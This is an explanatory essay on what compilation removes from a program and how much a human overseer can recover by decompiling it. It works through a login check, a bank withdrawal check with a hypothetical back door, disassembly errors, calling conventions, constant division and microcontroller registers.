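# Reading source code and reading decompiled machine code: what each lets a human overseer know about a program

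## Source code, machine code and the tools that translate between them

Source code is the text that a programmer writes in a language such as C, Go or Rust. Programmers name the parts of a program, add comments and lay out the text so that people can follow it. Processors cannot execute this text directly, so a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions of one processor family. The result is a binary, a file of machine code and data that is ready to run.

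Other tools translate in the opposite direction. A disassembler turns machine code into assembly, a text form with roughly one line per instruction. A decompiler goes further and produces pseudocode, which resembles C but may not compile. Security analysts rely on both for what they call reverse engineering, because they have only the binary for malware, device firmware and most commercial software. Anyone who checks a program with a decompiler reads pseudocode instead of source code, and what they lose depends on which information each translation step preserves.

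### From source to binary

Take a short C function that decides whether a user may log in:

```c
/* Lock the account after too many failed attempts. */
int may_log_in(const struct account *acct)
{
    return acct->failed_logins < MAX_FAILED_LOGINS;
}
```

Even someone who knows no C can guess most of this. The identifier `acct` stands for the location of one account's record. Elsewhere in the source, the programmer has defined that record as an identity number followed by a count of failed logins, and has set `MAX_FAILED_LOGINS` to 5.

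The manual of GCC, a widely used free compiler, divides the work into preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking, always in that order. Preprocessing pastes in shared definitions, puts the number 5 where `MAX_FAILED_LOGINS` stood and throws the comment away. Compilation proper checks the grammar and types, converts the program into an internal form, rewrites that form to run faster and emits assembly. For an x86-64 processor running Linux, with ordinary optimisation, the function comes out roughly like this:

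```
xor    eax, eax
cmp    dword ptr [rdi+8], 4
setle  al
ret
```

Here `eax` and `rdi` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. The first line sets the result to zero. The next compares 4 with the number stored eight bytes past the address in `rdi`. If that number is 4 or less, `setle` changes the result to one, and `ret` returns to whatever code called the function. "Less than 5" has become "at most 4", which is the same test for whole numbers. A patient reader can still recover the test from these lines, but nothing in them shows that it concerns accounts and logins.

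The assembler then encodes the four lines as ten bytes, `31 C0 83 7F 08 04 0F 9E C0 C3` in hexadecimal, and stores them in an object file with the other functions from the same source file. The linker combines the object files with library code into one executable and sets the relative positions of their contents. Someone who opened the executable in a text editor would see gibberish with an occasional readable error message.

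### Symbols, debug information and optimisation levels

How much a reader can learn from machine code depends heavily on build settings. Object files carry symbols, the names of functions and data, because the linker uses them to match a call to `may_log_in` in one file with its definition in another. A finished program can run without most of these symbols, and developers often strip them from the release to make the file smaller or harder to analyze. The names of functions in shared libraries usually stay, since the operating system uses them to connect the program to the libraries at start-up. An analyst can therefore often still see that a stripped binary opens a network connection or deletes a file, and many investigations start there.

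Debug information, which the compiler adds if the developer asks for it, is much richer. It links machine code to source lines and describes variables and types. With it, a decompiler could print `acct` and `failed_logins` in the right places, though the comment would still be missing. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes how VarBERT, a system for guessing variable names, gets its training data. Its developers compile the same source once with debug information and once stripped, decompile both, and match up the variables, which gives them examples with known answers.

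The optimisation level also affects how closely machine code follows the source. At GCC's lowest setting, `-O0`, the compiler translates almost statement by statement, and the login function takes about ten instructions instead of four. Most released software uses `-O2` or a similar level, where the compiler freely reorders, merges and deletes code as long as the required behaviour stays the same. It may also inline a short function, which means copying it into each place that calls it. After inlining, `may_log_in` might not exist as a separate function, and its comparison would be inside a longer login routine.

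Unoptimised binaries are easier to decompile, so a decompiler that does well on them may not do well on optimised ones. Abusabha and Hwang flag a method for recovering C's `switch` statements whose inventors evaluated it only on unoptimised GCC binaries (built at `-O0`).

### From binary back to pseudocode

Four decompilers come up often. The US National Security Agency released Ghidra as free software in 2019. Hex-Rays is the commercial decompiler that works with IDA, a long-established disassembler. Binary Ninja is a newer commercial alternative, and angr, an open-source analysis framework that came out of university research, includes its own decompiler. Decompilation dates from the 1960s, but Abusabha and Hwang trace the design of most current tools to work in the 1990s by Cristina Cifuentes and colleagues, who organized a decompiler as a compiler's stages in reverse.

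A decompiler first disassembles the binary. Instructions and data can be side by side, and some jumps go to addresses that the program computes only as it runs, so disassembly sometimes relies on guesses about which bytes are code. The decompiler then translates each instruction into a simpler intermediate language that does not depend on the processor, such as Ghidra's P-code or Hex-Rays' microcode. One instruction may become several small steps, which include side effects that the assembly leaves implicit.

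The decompiler then performs data-flow analysis. It tracks where each value comes from and where the program uses it, combines chains of small steps into single expressions and drops unused results. In the login function, the zeroing, the comparison and the `setle` become a single test of whether the number at `rdi+8` is at most 4. The decompiler also infers types from how the code uses values. Using `rdi` as an address suggests that it holds a pointer, and a signed four-byte comparison suggests an ordinary C integer. The kind of data the pointer leads to is harder to infer, because the only clue is an offset of eight bytes. Some tools also compare functions against a catalogue of known library code, so that an analyst doesn't have to decipher a standard routine for copying text.

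Machine code has no loops or `if` statements, only jumps. The decompiler therefore draws a graph of the possible paths through each function and searches it for shapes that C can express, such as a loop or a two-way branch. Where no shape fits, it falls back on `goto`, a bare jump that programmers mostly avoid because it is hard to follow. Then it prints the text. For the stripped login function an analyst would get something close to this:

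```c
bool sub_1140(long a1)
{
    return *(int *)(a1 + 8) <= 4;
}
```

The decompiler has made up the name `sub_1140` from the function's address, and `a1` means only "first argument".

Newer decompilers use language models, either to translate machine code straight into source-like text or to tidy the output of a conventional tool. LLM4Decompile, which Abusabha and Hwang cover, has a version for each approach. Such models can supply plausible names and familiar phrasing, but their output may behave differently from the binary.

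### Readability is not fidelity

Readability is how easily a person can work out from a text what the program does and what it is for. Fidelity is how closely decompiled code matches the original, in either behaviour or wording. The pseudocode above gives the same answer as the source for every account, but shares almost none of its wording. Anyone who knows some C can tell what it computes, but nobody could tell what it is for. If a language model renamed the function `is_administrator`, the code would be easier to read, but the name would mislead the reader about the function's purpose.

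Decompiler designers have to choose between these aims, and they have argued most about how to handle `goto`. The research decompiler DREAM restructures code to remove `goto` statements. That usually helps the reader, though Abusabha and Hwang point out that aggressive removal can leave code deeply nested or duplicated. Some programmers also write `goto` on purpose. SAILR, a method built on angr, tries to identify the jumps that compiler optimisations introduced and undo only those, which keeps the result closer to the structure the programmer chose. FoxDec prioritises correctness over readability. Its developers check the recovered paths with a proof assistant, which is software that verifies mathematical proofs. Where the tool cannot establish a variable's original type, it reinterprets the raw bytes instead of guessing.

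The strictest standard in the survey comes from Decompetition, a system in which people refine decompiled code by hand. It defines "perfect decompilation" as source that compiles to a byte-for-byte equivalent of the original binary. This is a demanding test of behaviour and gives people a clear point at which to stop, but it doesn't test names. A function named `sub_1140` and one named `may_log_in` can be the same ten bytes once their names are stripped from the binary, so code could meet this standard and still be very hard to read.

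### What an overseer may want to know

An overseer here is anyone who has to decide whether a program is fit to use, such as a security auditor, a regulator or a company's own reviewer. An overseer may ask what the program does, what it is meant to do, or whether the program they examined is the one that runs. People often treat these as one question, but source code and binaries are not equally useful for answering all three.

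*Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and two defence research offices, sets a high standard for knowing what a program does. It asks for verification of functionality, safety and security in "normal, abnormal, and hostile" conditions. In principle an analyst can work towards that standard from either source code or decompiled code. Both approaches have the same limits, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI-assisted reverse engineering, describes for binaries. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it covers paths that no test triggers, but it has to approximate. Dynamic analysis examines the program as it runs, so it covers only the executions that somebody tried. Having the source makes the work easier but removes neither limit. CISA complains that manufacturers, who normally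 have their own source, build software that "greatly outstrips their ability to understand it".

A program's *intended* behavior is harder to work out from a binary. Suppose a company's policy is to lock an account after three failed logins. A reviewer who sees `MAX_FAILED_LOGINS` set to 5 in the source has found a mistake. In the pseudocode, the same limit appears as a comparison with 4, which gives the reviewer no particular reason to object unless they have already worked out what the number counts. *SoK* lists design intent, along with names and types, among the things that compilation may permanently destroy. But names and comments are only as reliable as the people who wrote them. Someone who writes a backdoor, hidden code that gives someone access the users never agreed to, can label it as routine maintenance. That label can mislead a reader of the source, but not someone reading pseudocode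 in which it doesn't appear.

The binary has a clear advantage over source code on only one question, whether the program being read is the one that runs, because the processor executes machine code. A compiler bug, a compromised build server or a mix-up of versions can leave users with a binary that does not correspond to the source a reviewer approved. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file and can compare it with the one on offer. Reading a binary does not show what a machine runs either if that machine has a different copy installed.

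Most organisations that depend on software cannot answer these questions for themselves. CISA reports that operators rely instead on suppliers' assurances about how they develop software, on monitoring, and on lists of a product's components. It considers these useful but not enough for national security or critical infrastructure.

### How much software this concerns

AI systems now write a large part of the new code that someone should check. GitHub, the biggest site for storing and sharing source code, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026 that began as an AI agent's draft. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), that was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. The figure includes proposals that were not accepted.

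*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a lower share for accepted changes. Across 1,152 repositories (stores of a project's code), an average of 16.4% of merged, or accepted, pull requests showed traceable AI use in the second quarter of 2026, up from 8.8% the quarter before. Those pull requests accounted for 20.6% of merged lines. The true shares are probably higher, because the method cannot detect suggestions that a programmer accepts inside an editor or copies from a chatbot. The share is also higher at some companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said 75% of its new code is AI-generated, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

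Much important software reaches its users only as binaries. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that monthly active Windows devices had passed 1.6 billion, and almost none of their owners can see the source code. Windows is still easier to examine than some other software, because Microsoft publishes symbol files that name many of its functions and lets some governments inspect the source under agreement. Governments evidently value such access. CISA notes that Russia has demanded details of foreign companies' software as a condition of entering its market.

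So far, AI systems have mostly written source code, which people can read if they have the time. Some proposals would have AI produce binaries directly, with no source code to read.

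## What a compiler removes and why it cannot be computed back

Anyone who reads a program only as a binary has to do without whatever the compiler threw away. A small check from an imaginary bank's software is enough to show most of what that is, and why no decompiler can restore all of it. The bank's programmer wrote this:

```c
struct holder {
    int  id;
    int  is_staff;
    long balance;
};

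/* Bank policy: staff may overdraw. Everyone else
   needs enough money to cover the withdrawal. */
int may_withdraw(const struct holder *h, long amount)
{
    if (h->is_staff)
        return 1;
    return h->balance >= amount;
}
```

The `struct` describes an account holder's record, with an identity number, a marker that is nonzero for bank employees, and a balance. The function takes the address of one record and an amount, and returns 1 if the withdrawal may go ahead and 0 if not.

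### The check on its way through the compiler

The compiler removes comments first, as in the login example. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE and its Data*, point out that each later stage also loses information, as the compiler turns the text into a tree of operations and then the tree into simpler internal code.

The field names last a little longer, because the compiler needs them to work out each field's position. On 64-bit Linux an `int` takes four bytes, so `id` is at offset 0 from the start of the record, `is_staff` at offset 4 and `balance` at offset 8. Once it has these offsets, the compiler no longer uses the names. *Code for y := x.f on various machines*, from an Oxford compilers course, shows this step for a record with four integer fields called d, e, f and g. The compiled code reaches f by adding 8 to the record's address.

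The names `h` and `amount` give way to the registers `rdi` and `rsi`, where Linux programs on x86-64 pass their first two arguments. Optimised assembly for the function might look like this (it is an illustration, not the recorded output of a particular compiler):

```
        mov    edx, dword ptr [rdi+4]
        mov    eax, 1
        test   edx, edx
        jne    done
        xor    eax, eax
        cmp    qword ptr [rdi+8], rsi
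        setge  al
done:   ret
```

The first line fetches the four bytes at offset 4, and the second sets the answer to 1. If the fetched value is not zero, `jne` jumps to the end and the answer stays 1. Otherwise the code resets the answer to 0, compares the eight-byte value at offset 8 with the requested amount, and sets the answer back to 1 if the value is at least as large. Even the label `done` exists only in the assembly text, and the machine code has a number of bytes to skip in its place.

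Once the developer strips the binary, the name `may_withdraw` disappears as well, and a decompiler would print something like this:

```c
bool sub_1180(long a1, long a2)
{
    return *(int *)(a1 + 4) != 0 || *(long *)(a1 + 8) >= a2;
}
```

The sign `||` means "or". A competent reader can see that a nonzero value at offset 4 makes the second comparison irrelevant, which is suspicious in any permission check. But the reader can't see that the value marks employees, or that the bank has a policy about them.

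### What goes and what stays

| In the source | In the stripped binary | In the withdrawal check |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Gone | No trace of the overdraft policy |
| Names of variables, fields and internal functions | Gone | `is_staff` is now "offset 4" |
| Types the programmer defined | Gone, apart from the sizes and positions the code uses | The record is an address plus 4 or 8 |
| Division into source files and modules | Mostly gone | Nothing places the function in, say, `withdrawals.c` |
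| Choice of loop or branch form | Gone wherever two forms give the same instructions | Two `return` lines have become one |
| Constants | Mostly there, sometimes altered | The 1 that means "yes" |
| Text strings | There | None here, but the calling code may hold a refusal message |
| Calls to outside libraries | There, usually with names | None here |
| Order of visible effects | Largely there | A caller that logs a withdrawal before paying still does so |

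Names are the largest loss by volume. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) reports that identifiers make up almost 70% of all the characters in code. The processor doesn't need these names, and compilation removes them, though some survive, such as the names of outside library functions.

A slide by Lacomis in *Project Proposal* shows how much a reader can still learn from what survives compilation. The original function computes the distance between two points, each a record with fields `x` and `y`. The decompiled version shows the records as plain arrays of integers, so `p1->y` becomes `a1[1]`. But the calls to the library functions `pow` and `sqrt` remain, and a reader who knows Pythagoras's theorem will recognise the square root of a sum of two squares as a distance. The withdrawal check contains no comparable clue to its purpose.

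A compiler removes types as well as their names. Reps, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, note that integers and addresses are indistinguishable at runtime, and that a stripped binary has no list of variables. An analyst has to infer types and variables from how the program uses its data, and some uses leave no evidence. The withdrawal check never touches `id`, so nothing in the function shows whether offset 0 holds a number, part of a name or unused padding. The record could also continue for another hundred bytes past the balance.

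Dramko and colleagues give two C loops that are written differently but compile to the same assembly. A decompiler can't determine from the assembly which one the programmer wrote, so it outputs whichever its designers thought easier to read.

Compilers can also alter the items that survive, such as constants, as when "less than 5" became "at most 4" in the login example. Embedded Computing Design's *Improving reliability and security by analyzing executables* notes that C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call. If each argument reads a line from a file, different compilers can produce programs that read the lines in a different order, and only the binary shows which order a program uses.

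The heavy losses come from compiling a language like C to machine code and then stripping the result. Debug information would prevent much of the loss, but Dramko and colleagues observe that malware authors and commercial vendors usually leave it out on purpose. Java compilers, by contrast, routinely keep field names. Under the Java Virtual Machine specification, reproduced in O'Reilly's *4.5. Fields*, each field's entry in a compiled class file includes a reference to its name. A compiled Java version of the bank's record would still contain the word `is_staff`, unless someone had run a tool to scramble it.

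### Two programs, one binary

Suppose that a different programmer had written the check:

```c
/* Back door. Set hidden_override on our own accounts and
   they can take out any sum. Don't tell the auditors. */
int may_withdraw(const struct holder *h, long amount)
{
    if (h->hidden_override)
        return 1;
    return h->balance >= amount;
}
```

The field is still the second `int` in the record, so it is still at offset 4. The compiler again discards the comment, and with the same compiler and settings, the two functions compile to identical bytes.

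No method can always recover the policy a programmer intended from the binary alone. Call the source with the legitimate overdraft rule S₁, the source with the back door S₂, and the binary they both compile to *b*. The correct answer is "staff may overdraw" if *b* came from S₁ and "back door" if it came from S₂. A method whose only input is *b* must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

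The argument applies to any method, however clever, including a decompiler, a language model or a team of experts with unlimited time. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because a method that answers "staff" with probability *p* can answer "back door" with probability at most 1 − *p*, so it is right at most half the time for at least one of the two programs.

This holds only if the programmer renames the field everywhere, the binary contains no debug information, and the name does not end up in a text string. C's `assert` macro, for instance, stops a program when a stated condition fails and prints that condition, so `assert(h->is_staff)` would store the text `h->is_staff` in the binary.

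Compilation can erase the types of variables as well as names and comments. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) gives pairs of C functions with different types that GCC 13.2 compiles to the same x86-64 assembly at `-O2`, so no tool can tell from that assembly alone which types the source used. In one pair, both functions flip every bit of a number, using the same instruction whether the number is one byte long or four. In another pair, one function finds a position within a text and the other adds two integers, and the processor performs an addition in both cases.

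Their most drastic pair concerns operations. One function runs a loop that adds 1 to a number *n*, *n* times, and the other returns `n * 2`. Because the loop only doubles the number, the compiler removes it, and an analyst would never learn that the programmer had written one. Bosamiya and colleagues chose ordinary-looking code for these examples to show that the problem is common.

Linux developers have used the same property to check their edits. *objdiff* (Cooper, 2014) is a small script that saves the disassembly of a driver before and after a set of edits and compares the two. Cooper explained in the commit note *scripts* that he was tidying two cryptographic drivers and needed to confirm that commits changing over 90% of the lines had not accidentally changed the compiled code. He wrote in *staging* (2014) that he had already adjusted one driver so that he could check later clean-ups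 this way. Some of those clean-ups only renamed things. In *staging/skein*, Edge changed variables and record fields in that driver to lower case, turning `ctx->X` into `ctx->x` throughout. Edits on this scale can leave the object code unchanged, which reassures a maintainer but means that an analyst who has only the object code cannot see any of the rewriting.

A later correction to the script bears out the condition about debug information. Boyd found that the script reported false differences when developers built the kernel with debug symbols or with tables for reporting bugs, because both record line numbers, which shift when someone edits the source. His *scripts* commit made the script strip them before comparing.

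### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns only the program's purpose, and the binary still contains all of its behaviour. Both versions of the check let anyone with a nonzero value at offset 4 withdraw any sum, and an analyst can establish that from the pseudocode as firmly as from either version's source code. Bosamiya and colleagues argue that reverse engineers mostly want to know about behaviour. They built their tool to describe what a program does with each value, such as adding to it or using it as an address, rather than to recover the type the programmer intended.

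Nor does the proof forbid good guesses. It does show where the guesses come from. Since S₁ and S₂ both yield *b* with certainty, Bayes' rule gives

P(S₁ | *b*) / P(S₂ | *b*) = P(S₁) / P(S₂).

Reading the file does not change how likely the honest program is relative to the crooked one, so any preference between them rests on prior knowledge of how programmers usually write. That knowledge can be very good. Dramko and colleagues explain that programmers tend to write similar code in similar contexts, which is why statistical tools can often propose a sensible name for a variable. In published code, a marker that bypasses a permission check probably has a name like `is_admin` far more often than a name like `hidden_override`. A tool trained on such code would suggest the innocent name for both programs, and would be wrong about the crooked one, which an overseer most needs to catch.

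Context can be a better guide than habit, and the analyst can look for it by searching the rest of the binary for the code that writes to offset 4. If a routine sets the marker while importing a personnel file, and a nearby error message mentions employees, then "staff" is a reasonable reading. If the only write happens when someone logs in with one particular password built into the program, the analyst has found a back door, whatever the field was called. Bosamiya and colleagues accept that wider context can separate their paired functions, but add that someone could construct new pairs at that wider level, and at each level above it. In the bank's case that would mean two complete programs, identical in every instruction and message, whose programmers meant different things by them. As more of the program comes into view, though, the innocent and guilty explanations both have to fit more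 of the same behaviour, and at some point an overseer may stop caring which one the programmer had in mind.

### Code written for two audiences

In *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) give a general account of what the compiler discards. In their view, source code carries information through two channels. The algorithmic channel consists of the operations, which both processors and people read. The natural language channel consists mainly of names and comments, which are only for people. If a function is correctly named `quicksort`, a reader can tell what it does without stepping through the sorting method.

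For a given compiler and processor, a correct program has a single meaning for the machine, with probability 1. People usually guess what the author meant from cues in the text rather than work out what every statement does. Casalnuovo and colleagues therefore describe a human reader by a probability distribution over possible meanings, given the text. Familiar constructions and well-chosen names concentrate more of the probability on the right meaning than odd ones, which spread it out.

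In the bank example, someone who reads `may_withdraw` with its comment will conclude that it is almost certainly a staff overdraft rule. Someone who reads `sub_1180` has to consider that the rule could be for employees, favoured customers, test accounts, holders with an agreed credit line, or thieves. Both texts contain the same operations, so the difference comes entirely from the names and comments.

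The authors also claim that the channels constrain each other. Programmers think of both audiences while they write, so they settle on a few conventional forms where the language would allow many. For example, they write `i+1` much more readily than `1+i`, though the difference doesn't matter to a machine. The evidence comes from *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), in which Casalnuovo and others rewrote expressions without changing their meaning. The original versions were generally more predictable to language models, even with the identifiers masked, and this predictability correlated with human subjects' preferences. So even the way a programmer arranges operations contains cues for other people, and a compiler erases these too because it arranges operations to suit the processor.

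Such conventions also make plausible reconstruction possible. *NatGen* (2022) took ordinary code, rewrote it in deliberately awkward ways without changing what it did, and trained a model to turn it back into something a programmer would write. Such a model learns to produce natural code for given operations, which is what a decompiler's user wants. But it supplies typical wording, and the original author may have had a reason to choose different wording.

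*Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) still describes code in the theory's terms. But the theory began as a four-page proposal for further research, and the experiments behind it measure how predictable code is and which versions people prefer, not how much worse an auditor performs when the code has no names.

Casalnuovo and colleagues' discussion of disagreement between the channels may be the most useful part for auditors. A stale comment or a misleading function name is a sign that someone was confused, and perhaps that the code is wrong. They cite a tool that extracts rules from comments and checks whether the program obeys them. They also cite AsDroid, which found malicious apps by looking for mismatches between the text on an Android app's screen and what the app did when the user pressed a button, such as sending text messages. Such checks need two accounts of the same program,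 and AsDroid had both because screen text survives compilation. In the withdrawal check, the comment was the only statement of policy, and compilation removed it, so an auditor has nothing to compare the code with.

### Names can lie

Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that analysts use names and comments to decide where to focus their testing, but only in a "non-adversarial setting". Oversight is often adversarial. A sensible thief would keep the name `is_staff` and the comment about bank policy, and set the marker on his own account. One could therefore object that names are a liability and that a careful overseer should prefer the text without them.

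Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) warn in *WYSINWYX* ("What You See Is Not What You eXecute") that analysing source code can miss real bugs and vulnerabilities in the machine code. They give an example in which a function writes four values into an array with room for two. Under one Microsoft compiler, the fourth value overwrites the return address, the stored location where the program should continue when the function ends. The program then continues in a function that no line of the source calls. A typical source analyser might flag the array write, but it would never explore that path, because it assumes that functions return to their callers. Someone who analyses the machine code can see where the compiler put the return address.

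A well-known fault in password handling illustrates the same point and its limit. A careful programmer overwrites a password in memory once the program has finished with it, so that an attacker can't find it there later. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) warns in its C coding rules that a compiler may remove this step because nothing reads that memory again, so by the compiler's standards removing it doesn't change the program's behaviour. In 2002, Howard reported in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* that the wiping call had vanished from the assembly of a harmless-looking function, leaving the password in memory, although anyone who reviewed only the source would have approved the function.

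A reader who has only the binary may also miss the fault. MITRE's *CWE-14*, the entry for this fault in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that only the source shows whether the programmer meant to clear the memory. An experienced analyst who recognised the password might still flag the missing wipe, knowing that good programs wipe passwords. For data that is less obviously secret, the analyst would have no reason to expect a wipe. A reader needs both the source and the binary to see that the programmer asked for a wipe and the compiler removed it.

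The objection is therefore a reason to distrust names, but not to do without source, which contains the operations as well as the names. An overseer who has the source can use the same compiler and settings to produce the binary and study that too, but nobody can recover the original source from the binary. A suspicious reader can replace every name in the source with `v1`, `v2` and so on, and still have everything that a reader of the binary has. People may find it hard to ignore a misleading name, and experimenters have tested how much such names mislead them, but readers can guard against this weakness.

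A false name also gives an investigator something to check. A programmer who names a field `is_staff` is claiming that the marked accounts belong to staff, and the bank can compare those accounts with its payroll. Decompiled code identifies the field only by its position, such as "offset 4", which gives the investigator no such claim to check.

### What each text is evidence of

The operations in source code are evidence of what the program will do, provided that the binary was built from that source and the language defines the behaviour in question. The names and comments are evidence of what the author wanted readers to believe, which is usually, but not necessarily, what the author intended the program to do. A binary is the best evidence of what that file does when it runs, but its behaviour and any remaining strings are its only evidence of the author's purpose. Pseudocode is indirect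 evidence of the same behaviour, since it relies on the decompiler having interpreted the instructions correctly. Any names a tool has added to the pseudocode are not evidence of the author's purpose.

An overseer does not always need to know the author's purpose. If the bank's rules forbid all overdrafts, an analyst who has only the binary can report that accounts with a nonzero value at offset 4 break those rules, without knowing whether the programmer was dishonest or working from last year's policy. Losing the comment does the most harm when the rules aren't written down anywhere else.

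## How processor, memory addresses and file format change what a reader can recover

A C program can run on almost any processor if someone recompiles it for each one. Its machine code runs on only one family of processors, and usually under only one operating system. A reader of the binary may therefore need facts that are not in the file, such as an operating system's rules for calling functions or the layout of a particular chip, to work out what an instruction does. In source code, programmers either state such facts in words or leave them to the compiler.

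### One source, several machine codes

Every platform has a calling convention, a set of rules about where a function finds its arguments and leaves its result. *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets* (Mitsunari and Hoshino, 2026) shows the same C code compiled for two processors. The function's argument arrives in the register `edi` on an Intel Xeon and in `w0` on Apple's M4, which uses an ARM instruction set. The M4 can also halve a number and add it to another in one instruction, while the Xeon code needs two.

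The calling convention depends on the operating system as well as the processor. On x86-64, Linux programs pass the first argument in `rdi`, and Windows programs pass it in `rcx`. Someone who mistook the bank's withdrawal check for Windows code would not recognise its two arguments and might take them for values left over from earlier computation. Decompilers can usually identify the operating system from the file. Otherwise they must infer the convention from how the code uses its registers. Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable*, class this inference as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every program.

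The positions of fields in a record also vary. C's `long` type takes eight bytes on 64-bit Linux but four on 64-bit Windows, so the bank's record would shrink from 16 bytes to 12. An `int` field added after the balance would have the same name in the source for both builds, but it would be at offset 16 in the Linux build and offset 12 in the Windows build. An auditor who has worked out what each offset means in one binary may have to repeat that work for another build.

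### Addresses, jumps and data

Executable files on Linux, Windows and macOS use the ELF, PE and Mach-O formats, respectively. Each format has a header that identifies the processor and shows where the program's parts are and where execution starts. Firmware copied from a device's memory chip often has no header, so the analyst must work out which processor the device uses and where in memory it places the code. If the analyst gets that location wrong, fixed addresses in the code will lead to the wrong places.

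An absolute address is a fixed location in memory. A relative address is a distance, such as "32 bytes past this instruction", and it stays correct wherever the system loads the program. Object files contain relocations, which mark where the linker must fill in an address, but the finished program often no longer has them. Without them, a reader can't tell from the instruction `mov rax, 0x4000` alone whether it loads the address of a table or the number 16,384 (`0x` marks a hexadecimal number). Relative addressing removes this ambiguity for instructions but not for stored data, where a number may be the distance between two addresses.

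Compilers store the distances to a program's branches in a table when they translate C's `switch`, which chooses between branches according to a number. In an example from Engel and colleagues, a table at address 0x4024 holds the values −16 and −8. The program picks one, adds the table's address and jumps to the result, which is either 0x4014 or 0x401C. The code at 0x4014 sets the `switch` result to 0, and the code at 0x401C sets it to 42. This jump is called indirect because the instruction does not contain the destination. A tool that does not recognise the table may miss both branches.

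Data mixed in with the instructions can also mislead a disassembler. Engel and colleagues show a program in which a byte of data, `2A`, comes just before `C3`, the return instruction. The program jumps past `2A` to `C3`, but a disassembler that reads the two bytes together outputs a subtraction, `sub al, bl`.

A linear disassembler decodes bytes in order, so it would report the subtraction. A recursive disassembler follows the program's jumps, so it can skip the data, but it misses any code that the program reaches only through an indirect jump the tool can't resolve. In *SoK: All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied the source code of nine disassembly tools. The tools fill these gaps with rules of thumb, which can introduce new errors.

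*Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) tested five disassemblers on 40 benchmark programs by recording every instruction that executed and looking for it in each tool's output. In builds made with GCC, Ghidra 10.3.1 missed or misread executed instructions in 8 programs without optimisation and in 14 at the high setting `-O3`. The linear disassembler objdump made no such errors, but the method favours objdump because it can't detect data wrongly printed as code, which never executes. On average, the test runs executed only about half of the programs' source code.

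### Division without a division instruction

Sometimes a reader can recover what the programmer wrote by arithmetic alone. Suppose that the source contains `x / 10`, where `x` is an unsigned 32-bit number, a whole number from 0 to 2³² − 1. Processors divide slowly. On AMD's recent Zen 5 chips a division takes 11 to 19 cycles and a multiplication only 3, according to *Converting an Integer to a Decimal String in Under Two Nanoseconds* (2026). Compilers therefore avoid dividing. Godbolt (2025), in *Multiplying our way out of division*, prints a compiler's x86-64 output for a routine that turns a number into decimal digits. These are the lines that divide by 10:

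```
mov    esi, 3435973837
mov    edx, edi
imul   rdx, rsi
shr    rdx, 35
```

The first line loads a constant, 0xCCCCCCCD in hexadecimal. The second copies `x`, and the third multiplies the two. The last shifts the product right by 35 binary places, which divides it by 2³⁵ and drops the remainder. Neither the number 10 nor a division instruction appears in these lines.

The method works because ten times the constant is 34,359,738,370, which is 2³⁵ + 2. Multiplying by the constant and dividing by 2³⁵ is therefore almost the same as dividing by 10:

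x × 3,435,973,837 / 2³⁵ = x/10 + x/(5 × 2³⁵)

Since `x` is less than 2³², the surplus at the end is less than 1/40. `x`/10 is always at least 1/10 below the next whole number, so the surplus is too small to reach it, and dropping the fraction always gives the right answer. For `x` = 100, the product is 343,597,383,700. Ten times 2³⁵ is 343,597,383,680, so the result is 10, and the shift discards the remaining 20.

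Mitsunari and Hoshino report that the major compilers all replace division by a constant with multiplication. For about 23% of the divisors they checked, including 7, the multiplier needs 33 bits, so compilers have added a subtraction, a halving and an addition to keep the intermediate results within 32 bits. Mitsunari and Hoshino replaced this sequence with one multiplication by a different constant, and LLVM, the software on which the Clang compiler is built, has adopted the change. An analyst who recognizes division by 7 in older binaries will therefore see a different pattern in newer ones.

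Decompilers recognise many of these patterns and print an ordinary division. When they don't, a patient reader can still work out the division, because the instructions contain all the information needed. Nearby code may show what the division is for. Godbolt's routine adds 48 to each remainder, which converts a digit to its character code, so an experienced reader would guess that the routine prints a number.

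### A write that only the manual explains

Arithmetic is no help when the meaning of a number depends on hardware. Microcontrollers, the small computers in appliances and sensors, control their surroundings by writing to special addresses called registers (these are separate from the processor's own registers, such as `rdi`). mbedded.ninja, an engineering blog, gives this line of C for a microcontroller:

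```c
NRF_P0->OUTSET = (1 << 10); // Set P0.10 high
```

It switches on pin 10 of port 0, one of the metal contacts through which the chip controls other components. The expression `1 << 10` is a 1 moved ten binary places to the left, which makes 1,024, or 0x400. On Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52840 chip, a decompiler would show roughly this:

```c
*(int *)0x50000508 = 0x400;
```

A reader can see that the program writes 1,024 (0x400) to a fixed address, but nothing in the file connects that address with a pin. The reader needs the chip's manual for that. Nordic Semiconductor's manual lists 0x50000000 as the base address of port 0 and places the register OUTSET, described as "Set individual bits in GPIO port" (general-purpose input and output), 0x508 bytes later, at 0x50000508. Only bit 10 is set in 0x400, so the write affects only pin 10.

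The same lookup would fail with documentation for the wrong chip, because register addresses can differ between chips. Nordic Semiconductor lists a register with the same name and function at 0x50842508 for another of its products. An analyst therefore has to identify the chip first, perhaps by opening the device and reading the markings. Programmers rarely handle these addresses directly, because they use libraries prepared for each chip. A Rust library for the nRF52840, documented on Docs.rs, represents the register as a field named `outset` with a short description. After compilation only the address remains, but an analyst who knows the chip can recover the names by loading a list of its registers into a decompiler.

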